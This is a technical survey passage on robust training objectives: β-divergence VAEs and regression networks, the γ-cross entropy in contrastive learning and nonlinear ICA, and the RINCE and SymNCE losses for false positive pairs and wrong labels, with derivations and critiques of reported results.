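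When Akrami and colleagues used handwritten letters as outliers among the digits, the best β was about 0.01. Larger values did worse at every contamination level, and the model began to reject some ordinary digits. For greyscale pictures of shoes with a Gaussian decoder, they preferred β = 0.0007. Weighting alone hardly explains that setting, because with a decoder variance of 1 and pixels between 0 and 1, even an image reconstructed with the largest possible error in every pixel would keep 76% of the weight of a perfectly reconstructed one.

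They also tested lesion detection on brain scans, with 107 people for training, 12 for testing and simulated faults in 10% of the data. A model that does not reconstruct lesions should have large errors where they occur. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for random guessing, was 0.85 for the robust VAE and 0.20 for the standard one. The 0.20 means that the standard VAE usually reconstructed faulty pixels better than normal ones. For real stroke lesions, they show only example images, with poorer reconstructions.

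Tables often mix numbers and categories. Akrami, Aydore and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Variational Autoencoder for Tabular Data with β Divergence*, handle this mix by summing a separate β loss for each column. A record with one bad entry then loses weight mainly in that column, which suits cellwise contamination better than a single weight for the whole record. On three network-traffic datasets, a standard VAE detected attacks much less well once 1% of the training data were outliers, while the robust version's performance stayed stable. However, Akrami and colleagues chose β by detection performance on held-out data, which requires labelled attacks.

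### What the robust objective bounds

The standard VAE objective is a lower bound on log p(x), so raising it raises the guaranteed minimum likelihood. Akrami and colleagues also call their robust objective a lower bound, but they do not derive one, and it cannot be a lower bound on log p(x). As p(x) goes to zero, log p(x) falls without limit, and any lower bound must fall with it. The robust objective levels off instead, which makes it resistant to outliers.

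It does bound another quantity. Let H(x, z) be the robust reconstruction cost, the negative of the first two terms in the objective. For any q, the objective is at most

log ∫ p(z) exp(−H(x, z)) dz.

As β goes to 0, this becomes log p(x) up to a constant. For larger β, exp(−H) is not a probability density over x, so the objective is not a log-likelihood, and comparing its values for different β does not show which model fits better. The same is true of the objective of Futami and colleagues, which is a bound on the constant that normalises their replacement for the posterior.

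### Guarantees for regression networks

Bounded influence protects only against small contamination, but Ghosh and Jana prove that regression networks trained with the β-divergence have a breakdown point of one half for every β above 0 and up to 1, compared with zero for maximum likelihood. The theorem assumes that the model is correct for the clean data, that the errors have a log-concave density, and that the outlying targets go to infinity. It applies to the best possible fit, whereas their convergence theorem guarantees only that training approaches a stationary point, which may be a bad solution like the one at 20 in the Gaussian example.

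The error can still be large when the breakdown point is one half. In one experiment, a five-layer ReLU network was fitted to 800 points from a wavy curve. The ordinary noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, and the outliers were on average 2 units, or 20 standard deviations, too high. The table gives the mean squared error on clean test data, of which ordinary noise accounts for 0.01.

| Training loss | No outliers | 10% | 20% | 30% |
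|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.013 | 0.070 | 0.201 | 0.410 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.116 | 0.315 |
| β = 0.3 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| β = 1 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Tukey's loss | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.018 |

The failure at β = 0.1 comes partly from the loss itself, not only from a bad start. When we fit a single normal distribution to the same mixture of errors with β = 0.1, a narrow fit to the clean data has a lower loss than a wide fit that covers the outliers if 10% of the data are outliers, but a higher loss if 20% are. With β = 0.3, the narrow fit still has the lower loss at 30% outliers. If β is too small, the wrong fit can therefore minimize the loss, even though the theorem applies to that β.

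Tukey's loss, an older robust loss that ignores errors beyond a threshold, did nearly as well as the β-divergence here. Absolute error did much worse when Ghosh and Jana contaminated the inputs as well as the targets. On a surface with 20% such outliers, its test error was 0.137, about the same as squared error (0.134), while Tukey's loss reached 0.006 and β = 0.1 reached 0.005. Absolute error limits the slope of the loss for each error, but an outlying input multiplies that slope, so the outlier can still have a large effect on the fit.

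They also tried three real datasets without adding outliers. On the concrete data, β = 0.5 reduced the cross-validated error from 14.0 to 10.9. But this measure leaves out the 20% of test samples with the largest errors, so we can't tell from it whether the robust loss fit rare valid examples worse.

### Classifiers without a unique minimiser

Classical consistency proofs show that an estimate approaches one true parameter value as the data grow. Neural networks have no single true value because, for example, swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the predictions. Majumdar, Deo and colleagues (2026), in *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem*, instead prove convergence to the set of all parameters that give the correct class probabilities. The fitted parameters may keep moving within this set while the predictions settle.

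The paper studies S-divergences, a two-parameter family that includes the β-divergence, but the theorem as printed covers the ordinary log-likelihood of a two-class model with independent, uncontaminated samples. The argument requires a continuous loss with a limited average size and a bounded parameter space, so it should extend to the robust loss, which is bounded for every sample. This extension would show that minimising the robust loss gives the right answer on clean data, not that it resists outliers. A second theorem, on convergence to stationary points, assumes that every training step lowers the loss, which the paper's optimiser, Adam on small batches, does not guarantee.

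In the experiments, the robust loss matched cross-entropy on some clean datasets but not all. With small Transformers, it scored 84.1% against cross-entropy's 83.0% on tissue images, and 97.9% against 98.2% on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10 it scored 55.1% against 60.6%. On a set of skin images, some settings produced a classifier that always predicted the most common class.

Such failures are a known risk of weighting by p^β. An untrained classifier with 1,000 classes gives each label a probability of about 0.001, so at β = 0.5 every sample starts with about 3% of its normal weight. At that stage, the classifier gives correct and wrong labels equally low probabilities.

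### A Wasserstein penalty on the code

A VAE can also be made more robust by changing how it models the code. *Robust Variational Autoencoding with Wasserstein Penalty for Novelty Detection* (Lai, Zou and Lerman, 2023) gives each input a mixture of two code distributions. The first represents ordinary data, covers fewer dimensions and has a default weight of 5/6. The second represents outliers and can spread in every dimension. At test time, the decoder uses only codes from the first distribution.

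They also replace the squared reconstruction error with the unsquared distance between input and reconstruction, which limits the influence of a badly reconstructed sample. They replace the KL penalty with the Wasserstein-1 distance between the prior and the distribution of all codes together, which is the minimum average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The resulting objective is no longer the usual lower bound on log p(x).

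The Wasserstein penalty replaces the KL penalty much as a median might replace a mean. For two normal distributions with the same covariance, the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance between their centres, while the Wasserstein distance grows in proportion to it. Suppose the prior is centred at 0 and the two parts of the mixture must lie at least 6 apart. The KL penalty is lowest with the ordinary part at −1 and the outlier part at 5, whereas the Wasserstein penalty is lowest with them at 0 and 6.

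Lai and colleagues prove this for any mixture in which the ordinary part has more than half the weight. The proof covers only the penalty, not the reconstruction error. When the ordinary part has fewer dimensions, their result uses a squared version, the Wasserstein-2 distance, instead of the distance in the method. An earlier version of the work, *Novelty Detection via Robust Variational Autoencoding* (2020), says that the robustness proof holds "under a special setting".

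The method requires an additional network to estimate the Wasserstein distance, trained against the encoder as in a generative adversarial network, whereas the β-divergence VAE changes one term of the loss and adds no computation. Lai and colleagues consider training sets with up to 50% outliers and report state-of-the-art detection on standard benchmarks. None of the seven methods they compare against is a β-divergence VAE, so it is unclear from these benchmarks which of the two approaches works better.

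## Contrastive learning with the γ-cross entropy

The γ-divergence is easier to apply to contrastive learning than to a deep density model. A pair has only two possible labels, true or shuffled, so the correction term is a sum of two numbers instead of an integral over every possible image. Sasaki and Takenouchi use the resulting loss, the γ-cross entropy, to learn features from contaminated data. Their method differs from ordinary contrastive learning only in the formula that turns scores into a loss.

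### The loss for true and shuffled pairs

Logistic regression turns a pair's score r into a probability σ(r) that the pair is true. The γ-cross entropy uses a sharper version,

P = σ((1 + γ) · r),

and the loss is

−(1/γ) log [average of Pᵃ over true pairs + average of (1 − P)ᵃ over shuffled pairs], with a = γ/(1 + γ).

As γ goes to 0, minimising this loss becomes the same as logistic regression. For larger γ, a true pair with P near 0 adds almost nothing to the sum inside the logarithm, whereas its loss under logistic regression grows without limit as P approaches 0.

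On clean data the best score is the same for every γ. Differentiating the loss shows that a true pair pulls its score up with weight Pᵃ(1 − P), and a shuffled pair pushes its score down with weight (1 − P)ᵃP. (Both weights share a common factor, which does not affect the balance.) The pull and the push balance when

p(x, u) · Pᵃ(1 − P) = p(x)p(u) · (1 − P)ᵃP,

and solving for r gives the log of the density ratio. In the earlier example, a dog with a bark had a density ratio of 8. At γ = 1, P is then 64/65. This combination makes up 8% of true pairs, each with weight 0.0153, and 1% of shuffled pairs, each with weight 0.122. Both products are 0.0012.

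The next table shows how the weight of a true pair depends on its score.

| Score of a true pair | Logistic regression | γ = 1 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.018 | 0.000006 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.00005 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 10⁻¹¹ |

For strongly negative scores, the weight is close to e^(γr), the estimated density ratio raised to the power γ. Fitting a density model with a γ-divergence likewise weights each sample by its density raised to the power γ.

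The table also shows a drawback of a large γ. At γ = 10, a true pair has a weight of 0.27 at a score of 0 but only 0.007 at −0.5 and 0.004 at 0.5. The loss then depends almost entirely on the sign of each score. Many wrong density ratios give scores with the right sign everywhere, but the guarantees for recovering hidden sources require the correct ratio.

### The multiclass version

Time-contrastive learning predicts which segment of a recording a sample came from, so it needs a loss for many classes. With logits z, the probability of the recorded class y becomes

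P_y = exp((1 + γ)z_y) / Σ exp((1 + γ)z_k),

and the loss is −(1/γ) log [average of P_yᵃ over the samples].

The logarithm helps at the start of training. With 256 segments, an untrained classifier gives every recorded class a probability of about 1/256, so at γ = 5 every P_yᵃ is about 0.01. Differentiating the logarithm divides the gradient by the average of these values, which cancels the small common factor. The β-divergence has no such division, which is one reason classifiers trained with it can fail to start learning.

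### Training

One way to estimate the average over shuffled pairs is to permute the partners u at random, which gives as many shuffled pairs as true ones. Another is to combine every x in the batch with every u. A batch of 256 then gives 65,536 pairs, although 256 of them are true pairs. Sasaki and Takenouchi used the first method to recover hidden sources and the second for images.

Starting with a large γ is risky because the weights depend on the current scores, which are arbitrary in an untrained network. A valid pair that happens to start at a score of −2 has a weight of only 0.00005 at γ = 5, so training may never correct it. Sasaki and Takenouchi therefore begin with the ordinary loss or something close to it:

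- For hidden sources, they started at γ = 0, which is logistic regression, and raised γ in steps every 100 epochs until it reached 5. Training lasted 1,600 epochs.
- For images, they trained for ten epochs at γ = 0.1 and then switched to γ = 5 or γ = 10.

The warm start should be short, because a robust loss no longer protects a network that has memorised the outliers.

### Why the influence is bounded

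Suppose that only the partner is an outlier, ū, and that x is ordinary. The influence of ū on the parameters is then

V⁻¹ · average over x of { [(1 − P)^(1/(1+γ)) − P^(1/(1+γ))] · [P(1 − P)]ᵃ · g(x, ū) }.

Here g is again the gradient of the score and can grow without limit. The difference in the left-hand brackets compares the pull from true pairs with the push from shuffled ones, lies between −1 and 1, and equals 0 at a score of 0. Logistic regression has a similar bounded difference but lacks the factor [P(1 − P)]ᵃ, which provides the protection against outliers. This factor shrinks like e^(−γ|r|) as the score becomes extreme in either direction. At γ = 0 it is 1 and the protection disappears.

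If g grows in proportion to the score, the product of g and its weight stays bounded, because |r| · e^(−γ|r|) never exceeds 1/(γe), which is 0.37 at γ = 1. The estimator is then B-robust. It is also redescending, because every g in the formula involves ū and has a weight that falls to zero as ū moves away.

The matrix V measures curvature on clean data and contains the same weights. A larger γ makes V smaller and V⁻¹ larger, which offsets part of the protection.

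When both members are outliers, x̄ and ū, the influence is V⁻¹ times

w₊g(x̄, ū) − Eₓ[w₋g(x, ū)] − Eᵤ[w₋g(x̄, u)] + E[w₋g(x, u)],

where w₊ = Pᵃ(1 − P) and w₋ = (1 − P)ᵃP, each computed for the pair in the g that follows it. The last average is over ordinary shuffled pairs. The estimator is still B-robust, but it is no longer redescending, because this last average does not involve the outliers and so remains however far away they are.

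If the score includes a free additive constant, the leftover influence does not change the features. A short calculation with the definition of V shows that the influence then affects only that constant.

All of this assumes that the score becomes extreme whenever an input does. In a real network, large terms can cancel and leave the score near 0 while g is very large. If this happens for a pair of outliers, the γ-cross entropy does not bound their influence.

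### Heavy contamination

Sasaki and Takenouchi also prove a result for large ε, which they call strong robustness. For outliers in the partner only, the sum inside the logarithm becomes

(1 − ε) · (clean sum) + ε · ν.

The outliers contribute ν, which is the average of Pᵃ over true pairs with an outlying partner plus the average of (1 − P)ᵃ over shuffled pairs with an outlying partner. If ν is close to zero, the factor 1 − ε drops out, as it does when fitting a density with the γ-divergence, and the best fit is almost the same as on clean data. This argument doesn't require ε to be small, and the paper mentions 20% as an example.

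ν is small only if the network gives very negative scores to true pairs that contain outliers and very positive scores to shuffled pairs that contain them. Sasaki and Takenouchi derive this by assuming that outliers lie in the tails of both the model's p(u|x) and its p(u), and that certain integrals are finite. They consider these assumptions reasonable in practice. An earlier result by Sasaki and colleagues also allows a large ε, but requires the outliers and the target to occupy separate regions.

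The condition on ν is hard to meet. In the earlier example, where static replaces a video frame's sound, true and shuffled pairs that contain static have the same distribution. Since Pᵃ + (1 − P)ᵃ is at least 1 for every P, ν is then at least 1 for any network, and the theorem gives no protection. Even when outliers depend on x, very positive scores for most shuffled pairs conflict with the correct density ratio, which averages exactly 1 over ordinary x for any given u.

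The loss still limits the damage from the static, because Pᵃ + (1 − P)ᵃ lies between 1 and 2^(1/(1+γ)), which is 1.12 at γ = 5. With 5% contamination, changing the scores of pairs with static changes the sum inside the logarithm by at most 0.006, while the clean sum at its best fit is between 1 and 2. Logistic regression has no such limit, because its loss on these pairs grows in proportion to the size of their scores.

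If both members of a pair can be outliers, only a weaker result holds, which Sasaki and Takenouchi call semistrong robustness. With 30% contamination, 70% of true pairs are ordinary, but only 49% of shuffled pairs have two ordinary members. Even if the outliers contribute nothing, this imbalance moves the best score from the log density ratio to

log density ratio − log(1 − ε),

which is 0.36 higher at ε = 30%. The shift is the same for every pair, so it matters to someone who wants the ratio itself but not to someone who only wants the features. It is also the large-ε counterpart of the leftover term in the influence function. The semistrong result again requires ν to be small, now with pairs of two outliers included.

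Nagumo and Fujisawa (2025) also address heavy contamination in their work on density ratios. They aim to estimate the ratio itself sparsely, so their work does not establish whether features learned by a deep network are robust.

### Recovering hidden sources

The clearest benefit so far is in time-contrastive learning. In the earlier experiment with 10% Laplace outliers, replacing the ordinary loss with the γ-cross entropy at γ = 1 raised the mean correlation between features and sources from 0.627 to 0.893. The web page *Robust time contrastive learning (RTCL)* provides a Python implementation built on Hiroshi Morioka's code for the ordinary method.

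The earlier two-segment example helps explain the gain. On clean data, a source value of 5 favours segment A over segment B by 9.3 nats. An outlier with this value in A already fits the clean classifier and has almost no gradient, but one in B looks mislabelled. Ordinary cross-entropy gives the outlier in B a weight of almost 1, while the γ-cross entropy at γ = 1 gives it about 0.0001. The γ-cross entropy can therefore preserve the correct feature, which keeps rising with the size of the source, despite the outliers.

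Results for permutation-contrastive learning, where u is the previous observation, depend more on γ. At contamination rates of 1% and 5%, Sasaki and colleagues found that γ = 10 recovered the sources less well than the ordinary loss. This fits the weights at γ = 10, which discard most of the information in the scores. When there are few outliers, suppressing them does little to offset the lost information.

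Sasaki and Takenouchi later tested the permutation method with γ raised gradually to 5. They generated 100,000 time points from ten sources. Each ordinary source value followed a Laplace distribution centred on 0.7 times the previous value. Outliers reversed this dependence, following a normal distribution centred on −0.7 times the previous value. They then mixed the sources with a random neural network of one to five layers. The previous observation serves as u, so both members of a pair could be outliers.

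With one mixing layer, every method recovered the sources well. Sasaki and Takenouchi attribute this to their preprocessing, which used a robust estimate to rescale and decorrelate the data. With two or more layers, recovery under logistic regression and the Donsker–Varadhan objective fell quickly as ε rose, while correlations under the γ-cross entropy stayed high over a wide range of ε. All results are averages over ten runs.

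On clean data, all three methods recovered the sources about equally well when there were many samples. With few samples, the Donsker–Varadhan objective tended to do better than the other two, so it may be the best choice for a short, clean recording, even though it is fragile to outliers.

A robust loss also cannot make up for an uninformative u. In a separate test without outliers, Sasaki and Takenouchi varied the number of entries in u. Recovery was poor under both the Donsker–Varadhan objective and the γ-cross entropy when u had fewer entries than x.

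### Causal discovery in brain scans

Sasaki and colleagues also applied their method to functional MRI data to find out which brain regions influence which others. Functional MRI measures brain activity indirectly through blood oxygen, and outliers are a known problem in such data.

Nonlinear ICA can help because it tries to recover the separate disturbances that drive each region. If region A influences region B and not the reverse, B's activity depends on the disturbances of both regions, while A's activity is independent of B's disturbance. Testing for these dependencies suggests which region influences the other.

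The method found causal relationships that Sasaki and colleagues consider plausible, but this is weak evidence that it resists outliers. The data came from one person, and nobody knows the true causal graph or which measurements were outliers. A wrong graph can also look plausible, especially when many connections between regions would make anatomical sense. The application shows that the method runs on real recordings, but the simulations are much better evidence of robustness.

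### Image features with 30% outliers

Sasaki and Takenouchi tested the loss on images by cutting each one into a top half, x, and a bottom half, u, so the network learned to tell which halves belonged together. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. To create outliers, they shuffled the pixels of whole images, which corrupts both halves, and set the contamination rate at 30%.

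The network had two convolutional layers and produced 200 features. The frozen features of the top half were scored with a linear classifier. The table gives the test accuracy in per cent without and with outliers, averaged over the end of training in ten runs. The f-divergence objective in the table also estimates the density ratio, and it gives each shuffled pair a weight of e^(r−1), which has no upper limit.

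| Loss | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ-cross entropy, γ = 5 | 92.4 → 92.2 | 80.2 → 79.9 | 44.6 → 44.6 |
| γ-cross entropy, γ = 10 | 92.5 → 92.2 | 80.2 → 79.9 | 44.7 → 44.6 |
| Logistic regression | 92.1 → 91.7 | 79.6 → 79.4 | 41.4 → 42.0 |
| InfoNCE | 91.4 → 91.1 | 79.5 → 79.1 | 44.2 → 44.5 |
| Donsker–Varadhan | 92.8 → 91.8 | 80.7 → 79.9 | 44.9 → 43.8 |
| f-divergence | 91.5 → 89.3 | 79.4 → 78.3 | 45.5 → 43.6 |

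The γ-cross entropy was the best method, or tied for best, on all three contaminated datasets. But most of its lead over InfoNCE is unrelated to outliers. At γ = 5, it led by 1.0 points on clean MNIST and 1.1 on contaminated MNIST. On CIFAR-10 its lead shrank from 0.4 points to 0.1, because InfoNCE scored 0.3 points higher with outliers than without. That gain is no larger than the standard deviation of the results, so it probably means only that the outliers did no measurable harm.

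The comparison with logistic regression is similar. On CIFAR-10, the γ-cross entropy was 3.2 points ahead without outliers and 2.6 points ahead with them. Suppressing outliers cannot explain the lead on data without outliers, so something else about the loss suits this dataset.

### Why the outliers did so little harm

In theory, none of the standard contrastive objectives is B-robust. In the image test, 30% outliers lowered InfoNCE's score by at most 0.4 points, while in the simulation with time segments, 10% outliers ruined the ordinary features. Several differences between the experiments could explain why the damage differed so much.

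Shuffling an image's pixels does not change their values, so the inputs stayed bounded, and the image network applied layer normalisation before its output layer, which bounded the features. The scores are therefore bounded for any fixed network parameters, and the proofs of unbounded influence do not apply. This bound also weakens the γ-cross entropy's protection, because its weights approach zero only for extreme scores.

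**Easily separated outliers.** Suppose shuffled images never resemble ordinary ones, and the two halves of a shuffled image share nothing except being noise. We can then work out the density ratio of the contaminated data at ε = 30%.

| Pair | Density ratio | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary halves | Clean ratio divided by 0.7 | Clean score + 0.36 |
| Two noise halves | 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 | 1.2 |
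| One of each | 0 | As low as possible |

So even logistic regression gives the correct answer for ordinary pairs, up to a constant. The constant does not affect InfoNCE, because adding the same number to every score does not change a softmax. If the network gives all noise images similar features, the pull towards a noise image's true partner also nearly cancels the push away from the other noise images. The result for ordinary pairs is consistent with the error theorem for nonlinear ICA, in which the error at an ordinary source value is zero if the outlier density there is zero. The Laplace outliers in the time-segment simulation did overlap with the target, so they changed the ratio where ordinary samples lie.

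**Spare features.** Overlap is less likely to explain the failure of the permutation method. The densities given for that simulation imply that an outlier's log-density under the target, summed over all ten sources, is on average about 20 nats lower than an ordinary sample's, so the outliers should be easy to recognise. But that network had only ten features for ten sources, and its score had to be a sum of one term per feature. An outlier disturbs all ten sources at once, which such a sum cannot represent well. The image network had 200 features, and could use some of them to separate noise from images while leaving the others almost unaffected. This explanation is a conjecture, and giving the permutation method extra features would test it.

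The accuracy of a ten-class linear classifier is a coarser measure of damage from contamination than correlation with the hidden sources. The correlation falls if contamination distorts any source, but the accuracy can stay the same when the damage is to details that the labels do not cover.

The theory predicts the ranking of the objectives better than it predicts how many points each one loses. The Donsker–Varadhan and f-divergence objectives, which weight shuffled pairs exponentially, lost between 0.8 and 2.2 points across the three datasets. Logistic regression, InfoNCE and the γ-cross entropy limit the weight of every pair, and none lost more than 0.4 points. So for images with easily recognised outliers, most of the available gain in robustness came from replacing an exponential weight with a bounded one.

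## Contrastive learning when some positive pairs are false

The shuffled images in the last experiment were easy to tell from real ones. False positive pairs are harder to spot, because each member looks normal on its own.

### Where false pairs come from

Image systems usually make a pair by cropping the same photograph twice, and a very small crop may show only sky. Video systems pair frames with their soundtrack, which may be background music or a narrator recorded in a studio. Some captions on web pages do not describe the images next to them. *Unlearning the Noisy Correspondence Makes CLIP More Robust* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that at least 3% of the pairs in CC3M, a dataset of about 3 million captioned images, are unrelated, even though its makers filtered it down from 500 million images.

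In the language of classification, a false pair is a shuffled pair with the wrong label, "true". If a fraction ε of the positive pairs are random matches, the density ratio that the network estimates becomes

(1 − ε) · clean ratio + ε.

This is an increasing function of the clean ratio, so a perfect fit would still rank every possible partner correctly. False pairs do harm because real networks have limited capacity and finite data, and because these pairs can contribute most of the gradient. The γ-cross entropy bounds the influence of outlying inputs, which is not designed to fix this problem.

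### Symmetric losses

Research on wrong labels offers a remedy. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, studied two-class losses ℓ(s, y), where s is the score and y is +1 or −1. A loss is symmetric if its values for the two labels add up to a constant:

ℓ(s, +1) + ℓ(s, −1) = c for every s.

If each label is wrong with probability ε, the expected loss on a sample is

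(1 − ε) · ℓ(s, y) + ε · [c − ℓ(s, y)] = (1 − 2ε) · ℓ(s, y) + εc.

For ε below 50%, this is the clean loss multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, so the best classifier is the same with and without the errors. The sigmoid loss, which is σ(−s) for a positive and σ(s) for a negative, meets the condition with c = 1. The logistic loss does not meet it, because its two values sum to 1.4 at a score of 0 and to 5.0 at a score of 5. A confident and correct score therefore incurs a large loss when the label is wrong. Ghosh and colleagues found that none of the standard convex losses is symmetric.

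If the error rate varies between samples, the guarantee is weaker. For a symmetric loss that is never negative, the fitted model's clean loss is at most 1/(1 − 2ε) times the lowest possible, where ε is now the highest error rate for any sample. When ε is 40%, this factor is 5.

### The RINCE loss

*Robust Contrastive Learning against Noisy Views* carries this idea over to contrastive learning. Let s₊ be the score of a sample with its recorded partner, let s₁ to s_K be its scores with K random partners, and let S be the sum of the exponentials of all K + 1 scores. The loss, Robust InfoNCE or RINCE, is

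−exp(q·s₊)/q + (λS)^q/q,

where q and λ lie between 0 and 1. As q goes to 0, it becomes InfoNCE plus a constant. At q = 1 it is

−(1 − λ) · exp(s₊) + λ · Σ exp(s_k),

a sum of symmetric losses of the form −y·eˢ. Switching from InfoNCE to RINCE takes one changed line of code.

If P is the probability that the InfoNCE softmax gives to the recorded partner, the gradient with respect to s₊ has size

exp(q·s₊) · (1 − λ^q · P^(1−q)).

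At q = 0 this is 1 − P, which is largest for badly matched pairs. For larger q, the exponential factor favours well-matched pairs instead. The table uses the earlier example (a temperature of 0.1 and 255 negatives at a cosine of 0) with λ = 0.01, and adds a valid but difficult pair at a cosine of 0.3. The last column assumes that the other 95% of pairs are easy.

| q | Easy true pair, cosine 0.9 | Hard true pair, cosine 0.3 | False pair, cosine 0 | Gradient share of 5% false pairs |
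|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (InfoNCE) | 0.03 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.27 | 1.00 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 81 | 4.4 | 0.99 | 0.06% |
| 1 | 8,022 | 20 | 0.99 | Below 0.001% |

At q = 0.5 the weighting has reversed, from about 0.03 against 1 to about 81 against 1. The middle column shows the drawback. InfoNCE gives the hard true pair 30 times the gradient of the easy one, whereas RINCE at q = 0.5 gives it about a twentieth of the easy one's gradient. The network therefore learns slowly from clean pairs that it does not yet match well, which are often the most informative.

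The effect of q depends on the temperature, because scores are cosines divided by τ. At τ = 0.5, even q = 1 gives the easy true pair only six times the gradient of the false one. A value of q that worked at one temperature may be far too strong at a lower one.

### How far the guarantees reach

The loss −y·eˢ can be negative, so the paper proves a separate bound for it. At an error rate of 40%, the clean loss is at most 4B plus 5 times the best value, where B is the largest absolute value the loss can take. With equal numbers of true and shuffled pairs, the best value cannot be below −B/2. The bound is then at least 1.5B, which tells us nothing new because the loss can never exceed B.

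For random false pairs, a direct calculation is more useful. Let A be the average of eˢ over clean true pairs and R its average over random pairs. At q = 1, the expected loss with a fraction ε of false pairs is

−(1 − λ) · [(1 − ε)A + εR] + λK·R.

If λ = 1/(K + 1), this equals −(1 − λ)(1 − ε)(A − R). The false pairs scale the loss down but do not move its minimum, whatever their share. For other values of λ, they have the same effect as changing λ. With 255 negatives and 20% false pairs, a λ of 0.01 has the same effect as a λ of 0.0115 on clean data.

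The paper also links RINCE to the Wasserstein dependency measure, which is the Wasserstein distance between the features of true pairs and those of shuffled pairs. The negative of the loss at q = 1 is at most L times this distance, and at most (1 − ε)L times the clean distance when a fraction ε of pairs are false. So lowering the loss on noisy data still raises a lower bound on the clean dependency. (The published proof requires a larger λ in the noisy case, but redoing the algebra shows that λ above 1/(K + 1) is enough.)

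The constant L contains the factor exp(1/τ)/τ, which is about 15 at τ = 0.5 and 220,000 at τ = 0.1, so the bound can be extremely loose. The bound also applies only at q = 1, while the large experiments use values of q from 0.1 to 0.6. At q = 1, the loss has a minimum only because the features have unit length. Without that constraint, a single pair with an extreme score could dominate training, so RINCE does not replace protection against outlying inputs.

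### Results on images, video and graphs

The controlled tests in *Robust Contrastive Learning against Noisy Views* use CIFAR-10, a temperature of 0.5 and linear classifiers on the features. One test created false pairs by cropping images again, to a fifth of their size, with 40% probability. Accuracy with InfoNCE fell from 91.1% to 87.3%, and RINCE at q = 1 reached 89.0%, recovering a little under half of the drop.

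Another test used supervised contrastive learning, which treats any two images with the same label as a positive pair. At the highest noise level, each affected label had a 40% chance of changing to a similar class, such as cat to dog or dog to cat. Nearly half of the pairs labelled "cat" then joined a cat to a dog. InfoNCE's score fell from 93.4% to 87.1%, while RINCE at q = 1 scored 91.6%.

The remaining benchmarks have whatever false pairs occur naturally.

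| Data and measure | InfoNCE | RINCE |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, SimCLR method, accuracy | 69.3% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet, MoCo v3 method, accuracy | 73.8% | 74.2% |
| Video with sound, accuracy on HMDB-51 | 57.8% | 61.6% |
| Video with sound, accuracy on UCF-101 | 88.6% | 88.8% |
| Social-network graphs (RDT-B), accuracy | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| Three sets of molecule and protein graphs, accuracy | 74.4% to 78.6% | 74.7% to 78.7% |

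RINCE's clearest gain is on HMDB-51, a set of human-action clips. The networks were first trained on Kinetics400 videos and their soundtracks, which often don't match, with q rising gradually from 0.01 to 0.4. On the less curated ACAV100M videos, InfoNCE stopped improving or got worse after about 150 epochs, while RINCE kept improving. This pattern would be expected if InfoNCE had begun to memorise the false pairs. In both cases, the whole network was trained further on the action labels before it was scored, so the scores don't measure the quality of the features alone.

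On the molecule and protein graphs, the gains are no larger than the variation between runs. InfoNCE can also match RINCE on graphs if only its temperature is tuned. *Understanding Contrastive Learning via Distributionally Robust Optimization* reports that tuned InfoNCE scored 90.7% on RDT-B and between 74.7% and 79.2% on the other three datasets.

### SymNCE and wrong labels

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Inclusive Theoretical Framework of Robust Supervised Contrastive Loss against Label Noise*, analyse supervised contrastive learning directly. Suppose there are C equally common classes, and a fraction γ of labels change to a random other class. With a = γC/(C − 1), they prove that for any contrastive loss

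noisy loss = (1 − a)² · clean loss + a(2 − a) · ΔR,

where ΔR is the average loss when a sample and its positive partner are drawn independently. With ten classes and 40% wrong labels, the weights are 0.31 and 0.69, so most of the training signal comes from meaningless pairs. The negatives need no correction because they come from the whole dataset regardless of label.

If ΔR is the same for every network, the best network does not change as long as γ is below (C − 1)/C. InfoNCE fails this condition. With many samples, its ΔR is, up to a constant,

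−(average similarity of random pairs) + average over samples of log(average of e^similarity).

This is smallest when all similarities are equal, so wrong labels push the network towards giving every input the same features. The theorem shows that a constant ΔR is sufficient for robustness, not that it is necessary. The argument therefore shows that InfoNCE lacks the guarantee, but not how large the damage is.

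To restore the guarantee, they add a term called reverse InfoNCE:

average score of the negatives − log(average of e^score over the positives).

The new term's ΔR cancels that of InfoNCE. The logarithm of an average of exponentials depends mainly on the largest scores, so the term pulls a sample mostly towards the positives it already resembles, which are likely to share its true class. SymNCE adds this term to InfoNCE with a weight between 0 and 1. The proof requires many positives per sample, which labels provide but ordinary self-supervised pairs do not.

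The next table gives their accuracies in per cent with random wrong labels.

| Wrong labels | CIFAR-10: InfoNCE | RINCE | SymNCE | CIFAR-100: InfoNCE | RINCE | SymNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.1 | 86.2 | 93.1 | 68.1 | 44.4 | 70.3 |
| 20% | 87.1 | 85.3 | 89.8 | 61.2 | 44.3 | 64.6 |
| 40% | 80.5 | 83.2 | 85.3 | 53.0 | 42.3 | 55.7 |
| 80% | 55.6 | 80.3 | 60.7 | 25.4 | 39.0 | 39.1 |

The wrong labels barely affect RINCE, but on clean data it loses 7 points on CIFAR-10 and 24 on CIFAR-100. Its settings were q = 0.5, λ = 0.01 and a temperature of 0.1, which together give hard true pairs a twentieth of the gradient of easy ones. The comparison probably exaggerates the drop, since Cui and colleagues kept RINCE's settings fixed but tuned SymNCE's weight on validation data. The drops were much smaller in the original CIFAR-10 tests, which used a temperature of 0.5, and this also suggests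 that RINCE needs careful tuning.

The linear classifiers were also trained on noisy labels, so the scores in the table reflect damage to both the features and the classifier. On a subset of Clothing1M, a set of shopping photographs with naturally occurring errors in an estimated 40% of its labels, SymNCE scored 65.2%, InfoNCE 62.5% and RINCE 43.3%.

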